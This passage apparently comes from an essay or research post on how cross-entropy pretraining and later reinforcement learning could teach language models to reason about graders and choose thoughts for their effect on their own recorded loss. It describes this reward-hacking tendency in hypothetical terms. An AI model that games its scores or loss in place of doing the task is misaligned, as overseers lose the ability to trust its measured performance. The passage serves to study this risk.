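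The coding experiment is relevant to pretraining because its updates were also cross-entropy updates. Text on the internet includes writing by students working toward grades, programmers trying to pass tests and, increasingly, language models reasoning about graders. A model trained to predict that text learns to reproduce how such writers reason about their own scores, though it might still write "rain" in the "banana" evaluation. Later reinforcement learning can then amplify this reasoning from a starting probability well above the one in ten thousand that takes so long to grow.

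The method of Hatamizadeh and colleagues falls between the two cases. The documents are fixed, but the model chooses its thoughts, and the average reward for a thought equals the amount by which it reduces cross-entropy. If the model came to choose thoughts for their expected effect on its recorded loss, the updates could strengthen that tendency, because on ordinary documents the same thoughts would also improve its predictions. The updates would strengthen a concern for the text itself just as much.
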